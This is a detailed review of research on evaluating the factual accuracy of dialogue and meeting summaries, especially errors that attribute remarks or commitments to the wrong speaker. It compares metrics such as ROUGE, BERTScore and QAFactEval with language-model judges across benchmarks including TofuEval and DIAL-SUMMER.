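In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) tested ROUGE-2 and BERTScore on an invented debate about office spending. John supports spending more on doughnuts, Paul thinks this is a waste of money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The researchers scored a faithful summary, two faulty ones and a legitimate paraphrase. The last column gives the results of their proposed remedy.

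| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's opinions exchanged | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Legitimate paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both standard metrics score the paraphrase lower than the summary that swaps John's and Paul's opinions. Swapping the opinions lowers BERTScore by 0.07, while paraphrasing lowers it by 0.17. Consistent with this, Cornell and colleagues found that assigning utterances from office meetings to random speakers did not appreciably lower the scores of the resulting summaries.

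The remedy is to rebuild each speaker's contribution from the summary. A language model reads only the summary and writes down what it reports about John: the issue he raised, his position, his arguments and his proposals. A program compares this text with what John actually said, does the same for the other speakers, and averages the scores. If the summary has swapped John's and Paul's opinions, John's rebuilt contribution contains Paul's view, and the program compares it only with John's words.

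This puts the four summaries in a better order, but the paraphrase scores only 0.06 higher than the exchanged opinions, in a single invented debate. The average is also almost the same for leaving Ringo out (0.51) as for misrepresenting John and Paul (0.50). A meeting summary can often omit a remark, but it shouldn't attribute the remark to someone else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also look at BERTScore's recall and precision separately. Low recall suggests that the summary left out part of a speech, and low precision suggests that it attributed something to the speaker that isn't in the speech.

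The researchers applied the method to 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, had summarised the debates. To check the rebuilding step, three experts judged what a Qwen3 model had extracted about 30 speakers, and 96% of their judgements were favourable. When the researchers repeated the step with three other models on 147 speeches, the resulting scores correlated with one another at 0.74 or higher. These checks support the extraction, but they don't establish that a low final score means an attribution error that a person would recognise.

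Many low scores came from omission. Two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the people who spoke in the middle of a debate. The differences between political parties also had much more to do with how much of a speech the summary kept than with whether the summary misrepresented it.

The method would need changes for meetings. A parliamentary speech is long enough to compare with a rebuilt version, but Tom contributes only two short turns. "Tom will send the budget by Friday" shares few words and little meaning with "OK, then I'll send it", so even a correct attribution could score poorly. The method also relies on BERTScore to check the content of what each person said. If a summary names Tom correctly but says he will not send the budget, the rebuilt contribution contains the same error, and one extra "not" may barely affect its score.

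### Metrics against human ratings of chats

Gao and Wan ran the broadest of the older tests. They collected 13 systems' summaries of 100 SAMSum chats and added the human references as a fourteenth set. Three students then rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency, meaning freedom from factual errors. An earlier attempt with crowd workers had failed because their average ratings hardly differed between systems.

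Gao and Wan then calculated two kinds of correlation between each metric and the ratings. For the system-level correlation, they averaged each system's scores over all chats and compared the 14 averages. For the summary-level correlation, they compared the 14 summaries of each chat separately and averaged the resulting correlations. The summary-level correlation matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular summary is wrong.

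| Metric | System level | Summary level |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| BARTScore, summary given source | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| FactCC (entailment) | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAE (entailment) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| FEQA (questions from the summary) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| QuestEval (questions from both texts) | 0.85 | 0.39 |

QuestEval ranks systems very well, but ranks summaries of the same chat only moderately well. No metric in the study scored above 0.46 for consistency at the summary level.

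The study design partly inflates ROUGE's modest system-level correlation. The 14 systems include the human references, which get a perfect ROUGE score of 1.00 because they are compared with themselves. Without them, the correlation calculated from Gao and Wan's published averages is about 0.32. One system copied the three longest messages from each chat, and students rated its consistency 4.39 out of 5, slightly above the human references. A model trained from scratch was rated only 1.57, but its ROUGE-1 score was slightly higher than the copying system's, at 0.33 compared with 0.30.

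When two students agreed and the third did not, Gao and Wan discarded the third rating as noise. They removed a fifth of the consistency ratings this way before calculating an agreement of 0.67, so that figure must overstate how far the students originally agreed. The ratings also combine all factual errors, so the correlations can't show which metric is best at finding a wrong speaker.

### Detecting each type of error

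Zhu and colleagues addressed that question more directly with *DiaSumFact*, which contains labelled sentences from summaries of SAMSum chats and short QMSum excerpts. A detector had to assign each sentence to one or more of six classes. The researchers adapted QAFactEval and DAE to this task, added two detectors of their own, and scored performance on each class with F1, calculated over labels instead of words.

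| Detector | No error | Entity | Coreference | Predicate | Average of six classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| DAE | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| BertMulti, trained on altered sentences | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| EnDeRanker, using BART trained on SAMSum | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The remaining two classes are circumstance errors and a catch-all for other errors. An average (macro F1) of about 0.25 is low, and it still overstates how well the detectors identify errors, because one of the six classes is "no error". QAFactEval averages only about 0.16 over the five error classes. Combining all four detectors raised the six-class average to 0.26 at most.

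Entity errors, which include wrong names, were the easiest to detect. That is mildly encouraging for speaker errors, although the class covers things as well as people. The best detector reached only 0.29 for coreference errors. QAFactEval scored zero for predicate errors, the class most likely to include a lost "not", because it generates no questions about verbs.

Tests on artificial errors can overstate how well a detector works. Zhu and colleagues trained the detector BertMulti on human-written sentences in which they had replaced names, pronouns or verbs. It correctly classified 98% of similar artificial examples but did far worse on errors made by summarisers.

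Their other detector, EnDeRanker, needs no labelled errors. It replaces each name in a summary sentence with the other names in the dialogue, one at a time, then ranks the original and the altered versions by the same average log probability that BARTScore uses. For the false summary of the budget meeting, it would compare "Lena will send the budget by Friday" with versions that name Tom and Priya. If Lena's version ranks too low, the program reports an error. It treats verbs and noun phrases in a similar way.

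This comparison avoids one weakness of BARTScore, whose total score alone can't distinguish an unlikely name from an unlikely phrase. The versions have nearly the same words, so an unusual phrase elsewhere in the sentence affects their scores about equally. But in a two-person chat the wrong name can never rank lower than second, so the method needs a strict cutoff. It also can't detect that the task belonged to nobody, because one of the names must rank first.

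### Testing the summariser with altered summaries

Wang and colleagues used a related idea to test summarisers themselves, in a multiple-choice test called FacEval. For accurate summaries, they used the human summaries of SAMSum's test chats and paraphrases made by translating these into another language and back. They altered summaries by rule, for instance by swapping speakers' names, replacing pronouns, or adding and removing "not". A summariser's score is the share of comparisons in which it gives the accurate summary a higher probability than the altered one, so guessing would give 50%.

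The results separate the errors that other tests combine. The larger version of BART preferred the correct summary to one with swapped speakers in 84.2% of comparisons, to one with altered pronouns in 89.1%, and to one with altered negation in 89.0%. For the smallest T5 model, the figures were 69.7%, 85.9% and 82.1%. Speaker changes were the hardest of the three for both models, by a much wider margin for T5. Both models are old, and automatically swapped names may be easier or harder to spot than real mistakes.

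To test whether FacEval measures accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained 164 summarisation models to differ in quality, making some worse by giving them less training data and others by corrupting their training dialogues. They then measured how well each metric ranked the models in the intended order, using a rank correlation in which 100 is perfect. FacEval averaged 96.3, BERTScore 94.2, ROUGE-2 94.1, an entailment metric 76.9 and FEQA 35.3.

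ROUGE and BERTScore do surprisingly well on this test, considering how easily they miss a changed name. This is probably because the test averages each model's scores over 819 chats, and poorly trained models write summaries that are worse in many ways at once. A metric can do well on this test without being able to find the one faulty sentence in an otherwise good summary.

FacEval also had an advantage, because Wang and colleagues trained the models on dialogues corrupted with the same kinds of alteration that they used to make the test's wrong answers. Nobody checked the intended ranking of the models against human ratings. Still, the speaker comparisons alone tracked that ranking closely, with correlations from 87.8 to 100 across the eight groups of models, compared with 40.9 to 96.5 for negation and 31.3 to 96.0 for pronouns.

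The test can help developers choose between models whose word probabilities are available, but a reader can't use it to check whether a particular meeting summary is right.

### Disagreements about meetings

The training method in CONFIT produced a direct conflict between a metric and human ratings. Tang and colleagues compared their annotators' ten-point faithfulness ratings with BARTScore, before and after the training. On 100 SAMSum chats, both measures rose for all three models. On 20 AMI meetings, the human ratings rose for all three while BARTScore fell:

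| Model | Human rating, before and after | BARTScore, before and after | Summaries with negation errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.85, 5.60 | −3.644, −3.669 | 20%, 15% |
| Pegasus | 5.25, 5.90 | −2.967, −3.369 | 5%, 15% |
| T5 | 4.15, 4.95 | −3.406, −3.798 | 25%, 0% |

Tang and colleagues attribute the conflict to imperfect automatic metrics. This is plausible, particularly for long transcripts. BART normally takes only about 1,024 tokens of input, less than a fifth of an AMI meeting, so BARTScore may have compared the summaries with little more than the opening of each transcript.

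The human ratings are also an imperfect standard. The error labels from the same meetings improved much less clearly than the ratings did. Wrong references barely changed, and negation errors rose for Pegasus. BART's BARTScore fell only slightly, so the evidence for the conflict comes mainly from the other two models.

On SAMSum, BARTScore rose most for T5, whose wrong-reference errors fell by 33 percentage points, and least for Pegasus, whose wrong-reference errors fell by seven. Missing information also fell most for T5 and least for Pegasus, so the BARTScore gains may not be due to the drop in wrong references.

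In *What's under the hood*, Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) had five models summarise each of 35 QMSum meetings and asked four graduate students to label eight types of error in the summaries. One type, wrong references, covers statements, opinions and actions credited to the wrong participant, but also participants whom the summary fails to mention. They then correlated ten metrics with the labels on the 35 summaries by one model, LED. A useful metric should have a clearly negative correlation, because its score should fall when the error is present.

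Wrong references correlated only weakly with scores from ROUGE-1 (−0.07), ROUGE-L (−0.04), BERTScore (0.09) and QuestEval (0.16). ROUGE-1 correlated more strongly with missing information (−0.40) and events in the wrong order (−0.41). This makes sense because leaving out a topic removes many shared words, while changing a name removes one. The severity of wrong references also showed no clear correlation with ROUGE-1 (−0.02) or BERTScore (0.08). The error scheme has no separate category for negation.

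These figures are rough because they come from only 35 summaries. The 95% confidence interval around ROUGE-1's −0.07 runs from about −0.39 to 0.27, so the data don't rule out a moderate ability to detect wrong references. LED was also a poor choice for this test, because models of its type rarely made such errors. GPT-3.5 and Zephyr-7B, the two prompted language models in the study, would have been better choices because wrong references were among their most common errors.

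One metric, perplexity, did correlate significantly with wrong references (0.44). It measures how surprising a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. Kirstein and colleagues conclude that it favours summaries with wrong references as long as they are fluent. But lower perplexity is better, so if they used the raw values, a positive correlation would mean that summaries with wrong references tended to get worse scores. They suggest giving a language model the annotators' guidelines and some examples as a more promising way to find complex errors.

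## How close do language-model judges come to human annotators?

Unlike a specialised metric, a language-model judge can be instructed to check who made each promise without first being trained on labelled errors. How well it matches human annotators depends on the prompt, the type of error and the model. Most of the evidence comes from short conversations: chats between two people, exchanges between a person and an AI assistant, and interview and council-meeting transcripts of about 1,000 words.

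### What the judge receives

For TofuEval, Tang and colleagues gave the judge a transcript and one sentence from a summary, and asked it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the transcript states or implies the sentence. They repeated the question for every sentence and counted a summary as faulty if the judge rejected at least one. They also tried showing the judge the whole summary and asking for a single verdict.

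Judging a summary sentence by sentence and combining the verdicts usually worked better than giving the whole summary a single verdict. It raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy from 56.6% to 74.7% on the main topics of council meetings, and from 58.2% to 63.7% on the main topics of interviews. The only exception among six models was GPT-3.5-Turbo on marginal interview topics, where the single verdict did better.

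But a sentence can be hard to judge on its own. If a summary reads "Lena will get the figures. She will send the budget", the judge can't tell who "she" is from the second sentence alone. Tang and colleagues found in an initial study that adding the earlier sentences made no difference, so they left that context out. A trial limited to wrong-reference errors might have found a difference. Ramnath and colleagues avoid the problem in DIAL-SUMMER by giving the judge the whole summary and asking for a verdict on each sentence.

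Combining sentence verdicts also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects a share f of sound sentences, and its mistakes fall at random. It will then wrongly reject

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

of the sound summaries that have n sentences. For four-sentence summaries, that is 19% if f is 5%, and 59% if f is 20%. On faulty summaries the rule is generous, because a judge that misses the wrong name but rejects a sound sentence still gets credit for finding a faulty summary.

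A prompt can also define error types, include worked examples, or ask for reasons. In TofuEval, asking for a short explanation after the verdict barely changed GPT-4's scores.

### GPT-4 against the specialised metrics

Tang and colleagues tested a June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their results are dated. They compared it with smaller language models and specialised metrics on about 30% of the TofuEval transcripts. The metrics produce scores, so the researchers used the remaining transcripts to choose the cutoff below which each metric rejects a sentence. They made no such adjustment for the language-model judges.

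The table gives balanced accuracy on single sentences, in per cent.

| Detector | Interviews, main topics | Interviews, marginal topics | Councils, main topics | Councils, marginal topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 67.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.6 | 68.9 | 56.0 | 65.0 |
| AlignScore | 69.2 | 76.2 | 61.2 | 78.6 |
| SummaC, simplest version | 66.1 | 73.9 | 63.9 | 80.6 |
| QAFactEval | 53.9 | 74.0 | 58.0 | 75.8 |

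GPT-4 had the highest score in three of the table's four columns, but two of the specialised metrics beat it on the main topics of interviews. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly did worse than the specialised metrics. Four open models, versions of Vicuna and WizardLM, scored between 48.4% and 61.9%, and some were no better than guessing.

Nearly every detector in the table was much better at detecting errors on marginal topics than on main topics. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because summaries of marginal topics contain more invented material, which most detectors spot fairly well. Speaker errors usually rearrange material that is in the transcript, so the lower scores on main topics are probably a better guide to how well these detectors would detect speaker errors.

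### Fewer errors found, but a higher score

When Tang and colleagues divided the faulty sentences by type of error, the specialised metrics caught more of every type than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 can still have higher balanced accuracy, as it does in most of the table, because balanced accuracy also depends on false alarms, which a count of caught errors leaves out. A program that rejected every sentence would catch every error, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

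GPT-4 was a lenient judge. On the main topics of interviews, it missed 68.8% of the faulty sentences but wrongly rejected only 1.4% of the sound ones. AlignScore missed 37.9% and wrongly rejected 23.9%, which gave it the higher balanced accuracy on these topics.

On the main topics of council meetings, false alarms decided the result the other way. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 3.5% of sound sentences and AlignScore 14.9%. GPT-4's balanced accuracy implies that it missed about 61.5% of the faulty sentences, close to AlignScore's 62.7%. (Tang and colleagues print a miss rate of 46.1% for GPT-4, but this seems to be its figure for whole summaries repeated in the wrong column.)

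At TofuEval's average error rate of 14.4%, 144 of every 1,000 sentences in such summaries would be faulty.

| Detector | Faulty sentences caught, of 144 | Sound sentences rejected, of 856 | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55 | 30 | about 65% |
| AlignScore | 54 | 128 | about 30% |
| SummaC, simplest version | 79 | 230 | about 25% |

A clerk who checks every line of the minutes anyway might prefer SummaC, which catches 24 more errors than GPT-4, but most people would stop reading its warnings. Warnings also become less reliable as summarisers improve. GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries had errors in 4.4% of sentences on these topics. If GPT-4 judged 1,000 of these sentences with the same miss and false-alarm rates, it would catch 17 of 44 errors and raise 33 false alarms, so two thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

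Tang and colleagues ran each judge three times. GPT-4's verdicts agreed almost perfectly across runs, with a kappa of 0.96 on interviews and 0.90 on council meetings, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's kappa was below 0.6 on both. GPT-4 therefore missed largely the same errors every time, so asking it repeatedly wouldn't have helped much.

### What would a human annotator score?

A balanced accuracy of 67.5% sounds poor, but human annotators would not score 100% against one another either. Kappa gives a rough idea of what they would score. If two annotators call the same share of items faulty, and we treat one of them as the judge and the other as the standard, then

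balanced accuracy = (1 + κ) / 2

In the earlier example, the two people with a kappa of 0.5 each called 20 of 100 summaries faulty and agreed on 84, so they both flagged 12 and both passed 72. If the first person's labels are taken as correct, the second catches 12 of 20 faulty summaries (60%) and passes 72 of 80 sound ones (90%). The average is 75%, which matches the formula.

In TofuEval, agreement between annotators had a kappa of 0.42 on interviews and 0.34 on council meetings. If the annotators flagged errors about equally often, one scored against another would have got roughly 71% on interviews and 67% on council meetings. GPT-4's scores on main topics are not far from that, at 64.9% on interviews and 67.5% on council meetings.

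This comparison probably favours GPT-4. It was scored against the final labels, after Tang and colleagues had removed the annotators' false alarms, whereas the kappas measure agreement between the annotators' first attempts. A careful annotator would probably have agreed more with the final labels than with a colleague's first attempt. Still, the low kappas are a reason not to count every point below 100% as the judge's error.

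### A separate prompt for each type of error

Detailed prompts helped when Ferracane and colleagues used ChatGPT to judge summaries of SAMSum and DialogSum chats. They compared three designs:

- One question: ChatGPT reads the chat and the whole summary and answers whether the chat supports everything in it.
- List and rate: ChatGPT lists the unsupported words. A second prompt then asks it to rate the support for each listed passage from 1 to 5, and only passages rated below 5 count as errors.
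- One prompt per type: ChatGPT searches for each of five error types with a separate prompt, then rates the passages as before.

In one of the five prompts, ChatGPT is instructed to look for referential errors: names and pronouns that refer to the wrong person or thing, and statements or actions attributed to the wrong speaker.

Each cell in the table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries, without and then with four worked examples in the prompt.

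| Design | Summaries by BART and similar systems | Summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 73.0%, 72.1% | 60.3%, 61.6% |
| List and rate | 73.5%, 72.2% | 63.9%, 64.8% |
| One prompt per type | 73.8%, 75.6% | 68.0%, 70.3% |

ChatGPT was worse at judging summaries written by language models than those written by older systems. Using a separate prompt for each of the five error types reduced this gap from more than ten points to about five. More prompts create more chances for false alarms, but balanced accuracy penalises false alarms, so the gain isn't simply due to ChatGPT flagging more. When Ferracane and colleagues checked which words ChatGPT marked, they saw a notable improvement for circumstantial inferences, such as calling Johnny "their son". The overall gain is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT got better at finding wrong speakers.

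The specialised metrics did very badly on the language models' summaries. QAFactEval scored 39.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ferracane and colleagues may have applied its cutoff backwards. They write that they classed scores above the cutoff as unfaithful, although QAFactEval gives higher scores to better-supported summaries. If they did this, the corrected score would be 60.2%, almost the same as ChatGPT's with one question. If they only described the cutoff wrongly, QAFactEval did worse than guessing on these chats.

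In the same study, the two linguists' marks overlapped with an F1 of about 67%, while ChatGPT's best result against the human marks was 33.2%. A judge may therefore be right to reject a summary but mark the wrong words, which is of limited use to someone who wants to correct it.

### "High accuracy" on whole meetings

For summaries of whole meetings, Kirstein and colleagues report that a language model can identify the errors in QMSum Mistake with high accuracy. That accuracy is hard to interpret because some error types are rare. Coreference errors, the category that includes speaker errors, occur in only 19% of the summaries, so a program that never reported one would be 81% accurate for that category.

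Kirstein and colleagues then had language models revise the summaries, using the mistakes that the model identified as feedback. The revised summaries were more relevant, informative, concise and coherent, but this doesn't show that the revisions corrected speaker errors, because a summary can have those qualities and still name the wrong person. For example, "Lena will send the budget by Friday" is just as concise and coherent if it was Tom who agreed to send it.

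### Wrong speakers and changed meanings

DIAL-SUMMER is the clearest test of attribution, because its labels separate wrong speakers from other errors. Ramnath and colleagues used a separate prompt for each error type. Each prompt defined the error, included worked examples, and required the judge to give its reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No" for each summary sentence. They repeated every judgement five times and combined the answers. As in TofuEval, a summary counts as faulty if the judge flags any of its sentences.

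The table gives balanced accuracy for summaries, then for sentences, in per cent.

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker misattribution | 70.8, 69.9 | 72.9, 69.2 | 69.7, 66.4 | 58.7, 55.9 |
| Wrong turn sequence | 78.4, 64.9 | 73.4, 63.6 | 72.7, 62.0 | 54.4, 52.6 |
| Viewpoint distortion | 78.0, 86.7 | 56.8, 76.1 | 52.0, 65.1 | 57.4, 63.5 |
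| Changed meaning | 55.0, 58.7 | 51.6, 53.6 | 51.9, 55.9 | 47.8, 50.3 |

On speaker misattribution, three of the four judges scored about 70% for summaries, and the differences among them are too small to rank them. At most 46 summaries contain a misattribution, so finding one more raises a judge's score by at least 1.1 points, and Claude's lead over GPT-5 could result from two summaries.

Comparing a judge's scores for sentences and summaries also gives a hint about its false alarms. A judge that wrongly flagged 17% of sound sentences would, if its mistakes fell at random, reject more than half of the sound four-sentence summaries and so score much lower on summaries than on sentences. GPT-5's two scores for speaker misattribution are nearly equal, so it probably raised few false alarms about speakers. Given its balanced accuracy of about 70%, it would then have missed about half of the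 misattributions. If so, GPT-5 was lenient about speaker errors, as GPT-4 had been about errors in general.

Claude showed the opposite pattern for viewpoint distortion, scoring 76.1% on sentences but only 56.8% on summaries, which suggests that it flagged at least one sound sentence in many summaries. For wrong turn sequence, all four judges did better on summaries than on sentences. Misordered turns usually affect two sentences, and a judge that flags only one still gets full credit for the summary.

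All four judges did badly on changed meaning. None scored above 55.1% for summaries, and even for sentences GPT-5 reached only 58.7%. Ramnath and colleagues think the models accept changes of meaning that their annotators marked as errors. This category is DIAL-SUMMER's closest equivalent to a test of commitment errors, but it also covers every other altered detail, so the scores don't measure how well the judges would detect errors about promises alone.

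These results understate what current models can do. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and newer models are available, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Ding and colleagues tested on PULSE. Ramnath and colleagues also acknowledge that they did little to refine their prompts and that doing more could have raised the scores. However, a meeting of colleagues would probably be harder for the same judges than these two-person conversations.

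### What error definitions change

In another experiment, Ramnath and colleagues asked the judges whether each sentence contained any hallucination, and varied only the prompt's definition of the term. The basic definition covers anything that contradicts the dialogue or adds to it. The others list the error types from TofuEval, from an earlier evaluation scheme, FineSurE, or from DIAL-SUMMER. The table shows balanced accuracy for whole summaries.

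| Definition in the prompt | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 66.1% | 65.4% | 64.4% | 60.1% |
| TofuEval | 62.9% | 64.8% | 63.8% | 61.3% |
| FineSurE | 67.2% | 66.5% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| DIAL-SUMMER | 67.2% | 68.4% | 61.0% | 63.3% |

Compared with the basic version, the DIAL-SUMMER list raised Claude's and Qwen's scores by about three points and GPT-5's by one, but lowered Llama's by more than three. On single sentences, every judge scored highest with this list, though Llama and Qwen stayed below 64%. On summaries, GPT-5 scored 0.04 points higher with FineSurE's list, although Ramnath and colleagues write that every judge except Llama did best with the DIAL-SUMMER list.

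DIAL-SUMMER presents the gains as evidence of the strength of its error types. But the annotators had used the same types, so the DIAL-SUMMER prompt tells the judge what they were looking for. For example, DIAL-SUMMER counts a wrong turn sequence as a hallucination, and a judge given only the basic definition might reasonably not flag it. TofuEval's list could have performed better than DIAL-SUMMER's on TofuEval's own labels. The safer conclusion for anyone building a judge for meetings is that the prompt should define errors in the same way as the annotation guidelines, and that even this adds only a few points.

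### Correct verdicts with unchecked reasons

The language-model judges in DIAL-SUMMER produced reasoning for every sentence, but Ramnath and colleagues didn't check it. A judge could therefore flag "Lena will send the budget by Friday" because nobody said the word "budget" on Friday, and its verdict would still count as correct if it matched the annotators' label. The reasoning could be checked against the annotators' written comments.

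For TofuEval, Tang and colleagues checked whether language models' explanations for rejecting a sentence matched those of human annotators. For each of six models, they took 20 sentences that both the model and a human annotator had rejected. Three of the authors, who didn't know which model had written each explanation, compared it with the annotator's. GPT-4's explanation matched in 80% of cases and the other models' in 40% to 60%. With only 20 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4 is about 58% to 92%.

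Even when GPT-4 was right to reject a sentence, about one in five of its explanations identified the wrong mistake. This matters particularly for attribution errors. If a summary assigns Tom's task to Lena, a person who is told only that the sentence is wrong may change the deadline and leave Lena's name in place.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, researchers at Cisco split summaries into individual claims, a finer unit than the sentence. The summaries cover 114 council meetings, company meetings and White House press briefings. GPT-5 extracts the claims, then GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 separately decide whether each one is accurate. They check the claims against a structured reference that lists topics, points and decisions, rather than against the transcript.

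The same two models drafted the references, and people reviewed only a minority of those drafts. If both models misidentified who accepted a task, the reference would contain the error and the judges might accept a summary that repeats it. The researchers report no blinded comparison of the judges' scores with human ratings, so the benchmark doesn't measure how close the judges come to human annotators.

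The two judges, Claude and GPT-5, differed in how many claims they accepted. Claude accepted 59% to 63% on average, compared with 52% to 54% for GPT-5. Their accuracy scores for a single summary differed by 11 to 14 points on average. The difference was enough to change which summariser came first on council meetings, with Claude ranking GPT-5-mini above GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 ranking them the other way round.

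The form of the question may matter even more than the choice of judge. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini compare each whole summary with the reference and give it one accuracy score. GPT-5.1's summaries of White House briefings averaged 0.986 out of 1 on this measure, but 0.420 under the claim-by-claim method. The two methods also used different judges, so the gap can't be attributed to the form of the question alone.

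The lower score may be wrong too, because the judges count a claim as inaccurate if the reference doesn't support it, even if the transcript does. Press briefings are full of names and figures that the references leave out. In one briefing, the judges marked an average of 31 of 48 claims as unsupported and none as contradicting the reference. By the same rule, the judges would count "Lena will have the figures on Thursday" as inaccurate if the reference for the budget meeting listed only Tom's promise.

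The benchmark doesn't isolate attribution errors either. It has no label for a wrong speaker or owner, so a claim that wrongly names Lena as the person who will send the budget could count as a factual error, a contradiction or unsupported content. Of the 9,738 issue labels the judges assigned to inaccurate claims, 91% were "unsupported" or "fabricated". The closest label to a commitment error is "changed certainty", which the judges used 131 times. It could cover an offer reported as a promise, but also a spokesperson's hedged forecast reported as certain.
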